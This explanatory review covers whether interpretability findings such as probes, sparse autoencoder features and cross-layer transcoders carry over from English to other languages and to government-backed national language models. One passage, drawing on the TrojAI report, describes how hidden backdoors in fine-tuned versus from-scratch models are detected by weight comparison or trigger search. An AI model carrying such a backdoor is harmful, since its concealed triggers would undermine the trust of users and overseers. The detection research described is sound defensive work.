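# Whether interpretability and honesty findings transfer to non-English and national language models

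## What is a national model, and what would it mean for a finding to transfer?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Further training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. Most of the text is English. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts the English share at roughly 92 to 95% for two American models, GPT-3 and Llama 3.

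Two bodies of research bear on whether people can rely on such models. Interpretability researchers look inside the network for the computations that produce an answer. Others measure honesty in a broad sense, including how often a model hallucinates and how well it is calibrated. A model hallucinates when it states as fact something false or unsupported by the source it was given, and it is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Both groups have worked mostly with English prompts and a handful of large model families. But people use the same models in many other languages, and a growing number of governments now pay for models of their own. Whether the English findings hold in other languages is a separate question from whether they hold in other models.

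### What counts as a national model

A national model, or sovereign model, is a language model that someone builds or adapts with a government's backing, or as a domestic alternative to foreign models, for a country's languages and needs. The wording is loose because nobody has agreed on a tighter one. Chae and colleagues, who work at Seoul National University, looked for an accepted definition in the academic literature and found none. They then read policy reports, industry memos and interviews to see how people use the term, and settled on three criteria:

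- Domestic companies or institutions do most of the development, usually in line with a national AI agenda or with public money.
- The training data come from local sources, or the developers select them to reflect the country's languages, culture and values.
- The developers present the model, openly or by implication, as a national alternative to the dominant, mainly English-centred models.

This definition is broad. Chae and colleagues count Alibaba's Qwen2 as sovereign because Alibaba tests it with an emphasis on Chinese, and they also count a large model from the French company Mistral, which describes its mission in terms of European autonomy. By contrast, the *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, excludes China and the United States. It requires a documented government commitment and a material contribution, which must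 be at least $250,000 where a model project discloses its budget.

South Korea's science ministry looks instead at where the model came from. Its national competition required a domestic model whose makers do everything from design to pretraining, which rules out a fine-tuned foreign model however well it performs, according to Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*. In January 2026 the government decided that the entry from Naver, the country's largest internet company, was not independent because it used a vision encoder, the part of a model that turns images into numbers, and its weights from a Chinese model, The Asia Business Daily reported. Naver's consortium and one other were eliminated in the first round, as The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) also reports. Yet an earlier Naver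 model is one of two that Chae and colleagues call a clearer case of a sovereign model than Qwen or Mistral.

In *Thomson* (2026), a report on a model of that name, the developers define sovereignty by governance rather than by data or origin. They argue that a sovereign model should be governed by a written set of principles that the public can read and help to shape. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) attributes the confusion over the term partly to older, unsettled arguments about internet and data sovereignty, and partly to governments' different aims, which range from security to cultural fit.

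Countries and languages also don't match one to one. *Large language models as attributes of statehood* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) gives the examples of Belgium and of Spain, whose language programme covers Basque, Galician, Valencian and Catalan and is also aimed at the Latin American market. So claiming that a finding holds in Spanish is different from claiming that it holds in Spain's model.

### How countries make them, and how many there are

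The ministry's concern with origin is the useful one for the question of transfer. There are three ways to make a national model.

*Training from scratch* starts with random parameters (also called weights), the adjustable numbers that make up a network, and sets all of them by training on raw text. It gives the most control and costs the most. *Continued pretraining* takes an existing model, nearly always one whose weights are public, and trains it further on a large body of new text, often in one language. *Fine-tuning* also starts from an existing model but uses a much smaller set of examples, typically questions with good answers, to change how it responds. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats the second and third as one pathway, since in both the government inherits a foreign model's general abilities and adds local knowledge and norms. It also notes that most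 "open-source" models publish only their weights, so whoever adapts one cannot fully see what data and training went into it.

Projects often combine the two. Typhoon, from the Thai company SCBX, and a Nordic model from AI Sweden both began as the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and Chae and colleagues describe them in one place as fine-tuned and in another as products of continued pretraining. (The same group tested how easily such models give in to harmful requests, a matter that belongs with the safety of adapted models.)

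The best count of this activity, CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (August 2026), lists 184 government-backed AI projects in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023. CNAS's index page, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, classifies 32% of the projects as models, 59% as infrastructure such as data centres and 9% as datasets.

Most of the model projects that disclose a base adapt a foreign open-weight model. Three-fifths of those foreign bases are American, and Meta's Llama is the most common, used in 14 of the 25 projects that name their base. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) reports that Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Taiwan's TAIDE and Greece's Krikri are built on Llama, Poland's PLLuM wholly or partly on Mistral, and the Emirati reasoning model K2-Think on Qwen. The bases of other models are less clear. Kazakhstan's AlemLLM, for example, is reportedly built on a proprietary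 Chinese model.

The from-scratch group is growing. CNAS's August article puts it at about 40% of all model projects, a new high, while the index page lists 21 such projects out of roughly 63, or a third. The most likely explanation is that the two figures use different denominators, since leaving out projects that disclose no build method would raise the share, but CNAS does not confirm this. About two-thirds of the from-scratch models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Some are larger, such as SK Telecom's A.X K1 in South Korea, which has 519 billion. On 26 November 2026 India launched Chariot-1, a language model and a speech model that a domestic company pretrained from scratch, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

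Anyone with enough hardware can examine the internals of most national models. Of the 50 language model projects in the index as of January 2026, Chavez counts 37 that release their weights in some form and six more that have promised to.

### Looking inside a model

An invented example can introduce most of the terms. A model reads restaurant reviews, and a researcher wants to know whether anything inside the model indicates that a review is a complaint.

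The network processes text in a stack of *layers*, each of which transforms the output of the one before. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, for each word or piece of a word. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations per word piece. At the end of "The soup was cold and the waiter shrugged", layer 16 therefore produces 4,096 numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point h.

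The researcher records h for 200 complaints and 200 favourable reviews, averages each group, and subtracts one average from the other. The result, v, is a *direction*, a line through the space of activations along which reviews run from praise to complaint. The researcher scores a new review by multiplying its h by v coordinate by coordinate and adding the products (h · v). This method is based on the linear representation hypothesis that models store concepts as directions and the intensity of a concept as distance along them. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) find support for the weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts work this way. The strong version, that all concepts do, is false for some models.

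A *probe* is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to read a property off a model's activations. A linear probe learns a weight for each coordinate and a cut-off, and might output the probability that a review is a complaint. Even if it classifies 95% of unseen reviews correctly, it may have learned only to detect mentions of waiters, if all the complaints in the sample mention them. Or the activations may contain the information without the model using it. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, and they would use probes only to generate hypotheses.

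Both methods need the researcher to know in advance what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does not. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each h as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each f measures how strongly that entry is active. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and pushes nearly all the f values to zero, so perhaps a few dozen entries out of tens of thousands describe any given word. Each entry is called a *feature*. To label a feature, a researcher reads the texts that activate it most. If the texts for entry 20,417 are all complaints about service, the researcher labels it "complaints about service".

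Reconstructing activations from a dictionary loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model with a tenth of its pretraining compute. The dictionary also depends on the text it was trained on, which matters more for other languages. SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations had one. A dictionary trained on English text could presumably lack features needed for Thai, so a missing feature might reflect a gap in the dictionary rather than in the model.

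A *causal test* settles whether a direction or feature matters. The researcher adds a multiple of v to the activations while the model runs, or subtracts the part of h that lies along v, and observes the model's behaviour. If the model uses the complaint direction to guess star ratings, removing that direction should turn one star into three, and removing a random direction should not. If removing the complaint direction changes nothing, the probe found a direction that the model doesn't use for this task.

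### Two kinds of transfer

Suppose the complaint direction passes every one of these tests in Llama 3, in English.

*Transfer across languages* means that a finding made in English holds when the same model works in another language. For example, the researcher gives Thai reviews to Llama 3. The weights have not changed, so the activation space is the same and the researcher can apply the English v directly.

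*Transfer across models* means that a finding made in one model holds in a separately trained or further trained model. For example, the reviews could stay in English while the model changes to Apertus, which Switzerland trained from scratch. The English v from the first model can't be used directly in Apertus. There is no reason to expect two networks that start from different random numbers to lay out their activations along the same axes, and their activations may have different numbers of coordinates. The researcher has to search for a new vector in Apertus, and then decide whether it represents the same thing as v.

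Deciding whether a finding transfers requires a standard for when parts of two models correspond. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways they could. They could do the same job, arise at the same stage of training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy the same region of the space of weights or activations. Doing the same job is the minimum. Trott tested these criteria on a very simple component, the attention head that looks back at the immediately preceding word piece, in four sizes of a small model called Pythia, with nine training runs of each size from different random starts. Even this simple component corresponded in some respects but not others. The heads emerged at nearly the same point in training across all sizes and runs, after about 1,000 steps or 2 billion word pieces,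 but their position in the network varied much more, especially between sizes.

Findings are more likely to transfer to a national model adapted from an existing one than to a model trained from scratch. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government programme on detecting hidden backdoors in AI models, notes that repeatedly fine-tuning one source model would probably produce models with similar weights, whereas training from scratch produced diverse ones. Comparing weights worked well for detecting backdoors in fine-tuned models, because the investigator could examine what had changed from the source. Searching for the input that triggers the backdoor worked better on models trained from scratch. By the same logic, a direction found in Llama 3 has a fair chance of being meaningful in Typhoon but almost none in Apertus, at least until someone finds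 the corresponding direction there.

Transfer across models and transfer across languages need separate evidence. Trott's 36 training runs test only transfer across models, since every Pythia model learned from English and every test sentence was English. An experiment on one multilingual model in twenty languages would show whether a finding holds across languages, but not whether it holds in other models. Sharkey and colleagues list transfer between model families (meaning whole architectures) as an open question, because nearly all the research concerns one architecture, the transformer.

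A national developer usually needs a finding about the new model in the new language, and even both kinds of evidence together may not provide it. The complaint direction might work for Thai in Llama 3 and for English in Typhoon but fail for Thai in Typhoon, because the extra training on Thai text reorganised the part of the model that handles Thai. The developer would find this out only by testing Typhoon in Thai.

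### Three strengths of transfer

"It transfers" can also be a stronger or weaker claim. The weakest version is that *the same signal is present*, for example that Thai complaints still score higher along v than favourable Thai reviews do. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen complaint scores higher than a randomly chosen favourable review, where 50% is no better than guessing. For a separately trained model, the equivalent claim is that a new direction meets the same functional definition.

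A stronger claim is that the signal *has the same effect on behaviour*, so that removing v raises the star rating in Thai about as much as in English. This claim can fail even if the first holds, because the model may represent the complaint along v but use something else to answer in Thai.

For a small team, the most important claim is that *a tool built on the signal works without rebuilding*. Suppose a developer builds an alarm to detect complaints in reviews. In English, complaints score between 3 and 5 and favourable reviews between −1 and 1, so the developer sets the alarm to go off at 2. In Thai, complaints score between 0.5 and 1.5 and favourable reviews between −3 and −1. Every Thai complaint still scores higher than every favourable Thai review, so the AUROC is 100%, but the alarm never goes off because no complaint reaches 2. Lowering the threshold would fix this, but choosing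 a new one requires labelled Thai reviews. For a low-resource language, one with little digital text or few language tools, labelled reviews may not exist.

These are not strictly ordered. An alarm only has to detect a signal reliably, so it can work on a correlate, as Sharkey and colleagues allow, provided the correlation holds in the new setting. A tool that steers the model also needs the causal effect.

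The same distinctions apply to findings about behaviour alone. A model's stated confidence might rank right answers above wrong ones as reliably in Swahili as in English. But a rule that sends every answer below 80% confidence to a human might still let through several times as many mistakes in Swahili.

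## Do models use the same internal features for different languages?

The complaint direction found in English can work on Thai reviews only if Llama 3 represents a Thai complaint in much the same way as an English one. Most evidence suggests that multilingual models partly do this, mainly in their middle layers.

The usual account is that models process text in three phases. In the early layers, activations depend heavily on the input language, because the network is still assembling word pieces into words. In the middle layers, sentences with the same meaning produce similar activations whatever language they are in. In the late layers, activations again differ by language, as the network moves towards particular words in the output language.

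Tezuka and Inoue (2025) tested this account in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*. They gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 the same questions in five languages and looked for neurons that push activations towards the shared region. Then they switched off the top 1,000, about 0.2% of the model's neurons. Normally, the model's activations for a sentence and its translation are much more similar than those for two unrelated sentences. Switching off these neurons removed most of that difference, but switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. The languages did not converge equally. Dutch and Italian stayed close to English throughout, while Japanese and Korean never fully joined the shared region, even in the middle layers.

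Sparse autoencoders show a similar pattern. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) applies them to Alibaba's Qwen models and compares the features that best indicate toxic text in each language. Languages share the most of these features in the middle layers, and the overlap varies considerably between language pairs.

### The circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025 Anthropic published a more detailed example from its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced which features led to the answer. Features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages and activated features for largeness. Other features tracked the language of the prompt and combined with these shared features to produce the right word for "large" in that language.

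Causal tests supported this reading. When the researchers replaced the oppositeness features with synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using. But they had to add the new features at about six times their natural strength, which suggests that the features are only part of the mechanism. The languages also shared these features only partly. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 had enough influence to stay in the simplified diagram for all three.

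A second experiment is relevant to small national models. The researchers took paragraphs on many topics with their French and Chinese translations, and divided the number of features active in both versions of a paragraph by the number active in either. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did, and the difference was especially clear for pairs with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. Two models from one company are weak evidence for a general rule about size. If the pattern does hold generally, a finding made in English is less likely to apply to other languages in a small model, and least likely for a language in another script.

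### Is the shared middle really English?

The claim that language models work internally in English goes back to *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024). The paper's main tool is the *logit lens*. A language model turns the activations of its last layer into a probability for every word piece in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer's activations, as if the network had stopped there.

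Wendler and colleagues used it on Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English. In one task, the prompt contained four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by *fleur* ("flower"), so the correct continuation was 花. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability. The probability of "flower" rose sharply around the middle. The Chinese word overtook it later and became dominant only in the last five layers. The pattern appeared in all three model sizes, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and with German, French and Russian.

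Wendler and colleagues argue that the middle layers work with concepts that belong to no language, but that in a model trained mostly on English these concepts lie closer to English words than to any others. The lens then shows "flower" because it is the nearest word. They prefer this explanation to the stronger claim that the model translates the question into English, works out the answer and translates it back. If they are right, an English direction should still be useful for a Thai prompt, even if the model never produces an English sentence internally.

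Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, asked how much of the English seen in intermediate layers comes from the lens. They applied different methods to the same activations, in up to 12 models and 27 languages. The plain logit lens leaned towards English. A *tuned lens*, which first learns a correction for each layer, leaned towards the language of the task, as did a clustering method that compares an activation with the typical activations for each language. None of these methods is neutral. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output, so it can erase a real English intermediate stage, which is why Wendler and colleagues had avoided it. The disagreement can't be settled by checking which method is right, because nobody can observe the "true" internal language.

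Differences between models under a single method are easier to interpret. When the task was to translate between two languages other than English, English competed strongly in Llama 2, less in the multilingual model Aya-23, and less still in Switzerland's Apertus. In Apertus, when the clustering method assigned a prompt to the wrong language, that language was almost never English. So the pull towards English seems to depend heavily on the training data, and it shouldn't be assumed in a national model with a different mix. (Models trained mainly on Japanese are another test, which belongs with the work on national models.)

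Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, trained a classifier to recognise about 200 languages from the activations of Llama 3.2 1B. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.91 in the first layer and never fell below 0.88, so a text's language is still identifiable in the model's middle layers. Martins and Dunn accept that the model could still share concepts across languages, because the same activations can hold both the meaning and the language. But the result suggests that the complaint alarm might fail in Thai because part of what marks a text as Thai may happen to lie along the complaint direction and lower every Thai review's score.

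Some systems also use English openly, by calling a translation tool. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studies this in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Translation made up 50.5% of Qwen3's tool calls and 18.0% of those made by the Indian model Sarvam. When the comparison controlled for length, removing the translation tool made the agents less consistent across languages, roughly in proportion to how much they had relied on it. Without that control, removal had appeared to help all four models in the experiment. Calls to a translator are little evidence of what a model's middle layers do, but the gap between Qwen3 and Sarvam is another sign that dependence on English varies between models.

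### Does sharing need English?

Retraining Llama 2 with less English to see what changes isn't feasible, so Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained small models for the purpose in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, first posted in November 2025. The training text was in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of it, depending on the model, and the other four languages split the rest equally. One further model was trained on equal parts of those four languages and no English. The main models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and a second set had 4 layers and 68.5 million.

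To look inside, the researchers used *cross-layer transcoders*, the same kind of tool that produced the Claude results. Each layer of a transformer contains a block, the MLP, that transforms the activations of each word piece separately. Where a sparse autoencoder describes activations, a transcoder uses the same kind of dictionary to imitate a computation, predicting what comes out of the MLP from what goes in:

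zₗ = ReLU(Eₗhₗ + bₗ)

m̂ₖ = D₁ₖz₁ + D₂ₖz₂ + … + Dₖₖzₖ + cₖ

Here hₗ is the input to the MLP at layer l, and zₗ lists how active each feature is, with ReLU setting negative values to zero. The E and D matrices hold learned weights, and b and c are constants. The second line predicts the MLP's output at layer k from the features of that layer and all earlier ones, which is why the transcoder is called "cross-layer". Because a feature at layer 3 can contribute directly to layer 9, researchers can calculate how strongly one feature affects another and draw the route from prompt to answer.

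Each feature then gets a score for how evenly it is active across the five languages. The score is 1 for a feature that responds equally often in all five, 0 for one that responds only to Arabic, and about 0.43 for one that responds only to French and German, equally often in each.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. This pattern appeared at every proportion of English, including in the model without English, where the score peaked in layers 5 and 6. It also appeared in the off-the-shelf Llama 3.2 1B. The 4-layer models did not show this pattern, so a network apparently needs some depth before the phases separate. English still had more influence as its share grew, with the overlap between its features and those of the other languages rising from 77% to 84%.

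A small set of features in the late layers was active on a large fraction of the text in one language. Switching these off and adding the corresponding features for another language moved the second language's word up the model's ranking, but moving it to first place usually took further changes.

Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the shared space comes from the architecture and not from the dominance of English. They have strong evidence that English dominance isn't needed, since sharing appeared without any English, but testing only one architecture does not establish that the architecture is the cause. Their mixtures also gave each of the other languages a larger share of the text than real ones do. At 90% English, each still had 2.5%, whereas Chinese had 0.13% of Llama 2's text. Their model had 178 million parameters, about a forty-fifth as many as the smaller Llama 3, which is too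 few to show whether more complex behaviour, such as refusing a request or admitting ignorance, also uses shared features.

The experiment helps explain why a model can share concepts across languages and still do worse in Arabic. Even with a vocabulary built from equal amounts of each language, Arabic words often broke into small fragments, which the model used its first few layers to reassemble. Serbian, which uses two scripts, allows a cleaner test of how spelling contributes. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on Arabic, Chinese or German, the features changed most in the late layers. If large models adapt the same way, a national model built on Llama would keep much of the shared features in its middle layers, but fine-tuning a small model is weak evidence for that.

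### Measuring how much two languages share

Tracing circuits is slow, so many researchers instead use a single score for how similar a model's activations are across languages, and the choice of score matters a great deal. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) compares four such scores on 21 models from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model on English examples of five tasks, tested it in up to nine other languages, and used rank correlation to check whether models with higher similarity scores also did better on these tests. A correlation of 1 means that the score and the test results put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

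| Measure | What it compares | Rank correlation with results in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| ILO (interlingual local overlap) | Whether an activation's five nearest neighbours include other languages | 0.90 |
| ANC (average neuron-wise correlation) | Whether each neuron responds alike to a sentence and its translation | 0.84 |
| GMM dominance | How often a word piece fits another language's cluster better than its own | 0.52 |
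| CKA (centered kernel alignment) | Whether sentences that are close together in one language are also close in the other | 0.14 |

CKA, a standard measure of representational similarity, barely distinguished a multilingual model from one trained almost entirely on English. The multilingual Qwen3-8B scored 0.63 and the English-trained OPT-6.7B scored 0.58, although Qwen3 performed far better in languages other than English.

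Holmström and colleagues attribute misleadingly high similarity between languages to the shape of the activation space. Activations tend to lie in a narrow cone, so they all point in nearly the same direction. Suppose that a model has only two activations per sentence, that the first is always 10, and that the second is 1 for complaints and −1 for praise. An English complaint is then (10, 1). If the model represents the Thai translation correctly, it is also (10, 1), and the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point the same way, is 1. If the model represents the Thai complaint as praise, the translation is (10, −1), and the similarity is (100 − 1)/101, or about 0.98. A researcher who saw 0.98 would report almost perfect sharing. Subtracting the average, (10, 0), from both before comparing them gives a similarity of −1, which correctly shows that the model represents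 the two sentences as opposites.

That repair isn't always enough. Suppose the first number varies from 10 to 50 with sentence length. Long sentences usually have long translations, so the pattern of distances between sentences will match in the two languages whether or not the model understands the Thai. Any score that gives most weight to the numbers that vary most will measure length instead of meaning.

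Real models are close to the toy case. The average cosine similarity between random pairs of activations was between 0.86 and 0.99. In several models, two dimensions accounted for 98% of the variation at the layer where sharing seemed to peak. A classifier given only those two dimensions could not tell the languages apart better than chance, while one given all the other dimensions was right 96 to 99% of the time. This fits Martins and Dunn's finding that information about the language never disappears. It is also a reason for caution in the dispute over latent English, because GMM dominance relies on the same kind of clustering.

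ILO was the only measure that still predicted performance within model families as well as between them. By that measure, size matters less than the Claude comparison might suggest, since the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 scored 0.70, while BLOOM-7.1B scored 0.40 and OPT-6.7B scored 0.15. A small national model with a good multilingual mix might therefore share a lot between languages. But all ten languages compared have plenty of text, so nobody knows whether ILO works for low-resource languages. These findings are also correlational, so a better training mix could raise both sharing and performance without one causing the other.

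### Grammar and the choice of output language

Causal tests avoid the problem of choosing a similarity score. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) studied three grammatical constructions in fifteen languages and four models of 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. One was subject-verb agreement, as in "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are". They searched for a single direction in a model's activations that controls the verb. Giving the singular sentence the plural sentence's value along that direction should change "is" to "are". They then applied each language's direction to sentences in every other language, such as the English direction to Italian sentences.

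Directions found in one language worked in others well above the level of the control tests, and they worked better between languages with similar grammar. Model size had no clear effect of its own. In mGPT, the one model with public training data, the amount of text in a language was strongly correlated with how well directions transferred for pronoun gender, but only weakly for the other two constructions. These correlations are suggestive at best because they cover only 7 to 13 languages per construction. They raise the possibility that a language with close grammatical relatives in the training data benefits more from English-language research than would be expected from its own share of the text.

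The output language seems to be set at earlier layers than the content. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) took passages that Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model from Google, translated well into English but badly into another language. They copied the activations at the end of the prompt from the English run into the other run, one layer at a time. Copying before layer 15 had almost no effect. Copying at layer 15 or 16 switched the output to English, whether the activations came from the same passage or a random one. The content began to carry over only at layer 17. In a reading test, copying from the same passage raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while copying from a different passage left it at chance.

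Other target languages took effect less often and later, mostly around layer 24. Copying from a Swedish run into a Norwegian Nynorsk one changed the language in 12% of cases. The order was the same in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less distinct in Llama. English therefore has a special place in these models, at least as the default language of the answer, whatever the concepts in the middle layers turn out to be. The experiment changed only one position in the prompt, so it shows where the information can affect the output, not where the model computes it.

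Qian and Scherrer also tried to produce the switch to English with features from a sparse autoencoder. Copying whole activations put 76 to 97% of the outputs into English. With the hand-checked features, only 0 to 5% were in English, even though the autoencoder reconstructed Gemma's activations well. A developer who looked for the signal for this switch only among labelled features would have missed it.

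## Does a feature identified in English keep its meaning and effect in other languages?

Most people who use a sparse autoencoder start from its feature labels. There are often tens of thousands of features, too many to check by hand, so another language model usually writes the labels from the texts that activate each feature most strongly. Public directories such as Neuronpedia list each feature under its label. If the texts used for labeling were mostly English, a label such as "complaints about service" describes what the feature responds to in English, and someone has to test whether it also holds in Thai or Serbian.

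Features found in English usually carry over in part to other languages, but less well to those that are rare in the training data or distant from English. Researchers have tested whether these features are active on the same content in other languages, whether they can detect that content, and whether changing them has the same effect on the model. Very few features pass this last, causal test in any language, but the ones that clearly do have worked in nearly every language tried.

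### One language in two scripts

Serbian is useful for testing feature labels because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, took 300 professionally translated sentences from news, educational and travel texts and prepared each in four versions: English, Russian, Serbian in Cyrillic and Serbian in Latin script. Each version also had a paraphrase, which native speakers checked, and an unrelated sentence of similar length. Karne ran all 3,600 texts through Google's Gemma-3-27B and used autoencoders with 16,384 features per layer to record which features were active at the last token of each text.

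Karne measured overlap as the Claude researchers did, dividing the number of features active in both texts by the number active in at least one. Suppose "The soup was cold" activates features for complaints, food, the past tense and English text, while a Russian paraphrase activates features for complaints, food and Russian text. The texts share two of the five features, so the overlap is 0.4.

The real average was almost the same. An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it had an overlap of 0.39, rising to 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, compared with 0.13 for an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one. An overlap of 0.39 is large, given that two English wordings of the same sentence reached only 0.63.

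This shows that the features as a group respond to meaning, but each label describes one feature. To test labels, Karne selected features that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence, and kept those whose labels named a topic rather than, say, a punctuation mark. The *miss rate* is the share of feature-sentence pairs in which the feature is not active on another version of the sentence. For example, if the complaint and food features both qualify on five restaurant sentences, there are ten pairs. If the feature is inactive on the English paraphrase in one pair and on the Serbian version in three, the miss rates are 10% and 30%.

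In layer 53 of Gemma's 62 layers, the features missed 7.3% of English paraphrases, 15.4% of Russian originals, 25.6% of Serbian sentences in Latin script and 34.6% of those in Cyrillic. The Serbian average, 30.1%, is about four times the English rate. The gap was much smaller in layer 16, where the features missed 21.0% of Serbian sentences and 14.8% of English paraphrases, and the miss rate was the same for both Serbian scripts.

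The ranking matches how much text there is on the web. English is the main language of 40 to 45% of pages, Russian of 6 to 7% and Serbian of about 0.25%, with more of the Serbian in Latin script than in Cyrillic. The widening gap in later layers also fits the three-phase account, in which late layers shift towards the output language. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, found 540 features in Llama 3.2 1B that were specific to one of 15 languages, mostly in the middle and late layers. Features common to at least nine of the languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers. An earlier layer therefore looks safer for a label that has to work in several languages.

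Small models may do worse. In Gemma-3-1B, the miss rate in layer 22 was 5.9% for English paraphrases and 53.8% for Serbian.

### Why the Serbian gap is an upper bound

Karne describes the cross-language figures as upper bounds because of how the features were selected. Every feature had to be active on the English original, and the English paraphrase rewords that text. Likewise, the Russian original rewords the Russian paraphrase. The selection therefore lowers the English and Russian miss rates but not the Serbian one, so part of the gap between 7.3% and 30.1% comes from the design. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, because neither script was used in the selection.

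Karne's manual check of 60 of the Serbian misses supports this. In that sample, 92% of the labels described the feature's strongest examples at least partly, but the labelled concept was present, even partly, in only 58% of the sentences that the features had missed. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. This counts as a miss, though the label described the English sentence poorly too. Many misses therefore reflect labels that were already incomplete in English.

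The test also covered only the last word piece, so a feature active only earlier in the sentence would count as a miss. When one feature fails, a more general one may be active instead, but Karne did not examine this. On the other hand, Serbian is closely related to Russian, and the test included only features that responded to Russian, so results might be worse for a more distant language.

### Finding toxic text with English features

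A detector can work even if its feature's label is imperfect, as long as the feature is active on the right texts. *Qwen-Scope* tested this with toxic text in 13 languages and Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Alibaba's researchers took 4,000 English texts, half of them toxic, and scored each feature by how much more often it was active on toxic texts than on clean ones. A feature active on 80% of the toxic texts and 5% of the clean ones would score 0.75. They kept up to ten of the highest-scoring features in a layer and flagged a new text as toxic if any of them was active anywhere in it. On 1,000 other English texts, this rule achieved an F1 score above 0.90 in both models.

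The researchers then applied the English features unchanged to the other languages. They worked well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. Transfer was better and more consistent in the larger model.

These results somewhat overstate how well the detector works. Half the test texts were toxic, so a detector that flagged everything would still have an F1 score of 0.67, which makes middling scores less impressive. The score for each language also comes from the layer that worked best for that language, and a developer without labelled Amharic texts could not know which layer that was for Amharic.

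Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, found a similar loss in Gemma 2, using texts from the same toxicity collection. They trained a classifier on all of an autoencoder's features instead of a selected few. F1 was 15 to 20% lower when they trained it on English and tested it on another language than when they trained it on the test language. Translating the texts into English first did not solve the problem.

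Finding new features for each language may require little data. In *Qwen-Scope*, a tenth of the original toxic examples, or about 200 texts, plus clean ones for comparison, was enough to keep about 99% of the performance, averaged over the 13 languages. A small team could collect that many for most national languages, but it would also need an autoencoder for its model.

### Changing whether a model translates

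Neither toxicity experiment shows that the model itself uses the features. Showing that requires a causal test, which *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides for translation. Wu and colleagues had earlier found a few features in Gemma 2 that seemed to make the model start translating, but only with English instructions and English source texts. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the search in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B, varying the languages of the instruction, source and translation.

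They first looked for features active during translation. In 98 examples, they recorded the features just before the source text, at the name of the target language, and at the end of the translation. A feature became a candidate if it was active in more than 60% of cases and among the 50 strongest at one of those points.

Next, they filtered the candidates for consistency. They switched off each feature and measured how the model's activations changed at the last word piece. They kept the feature if at least 95% of the variation in those changes lay along a single line, so that removing it pushed the activations in much the same direction each time. This filter removes features with erratic effects, but it can keep features whose effects are small or unrelated to translation.

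For the final, causal test, the researchers doubled the feature or set it to zero at the end of the prompt on 862 new examples. They scored the output with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. The unmodified models scored between about 52 and 78. If the feature starts translation, doubling it should raise the score and removing it should lower it.

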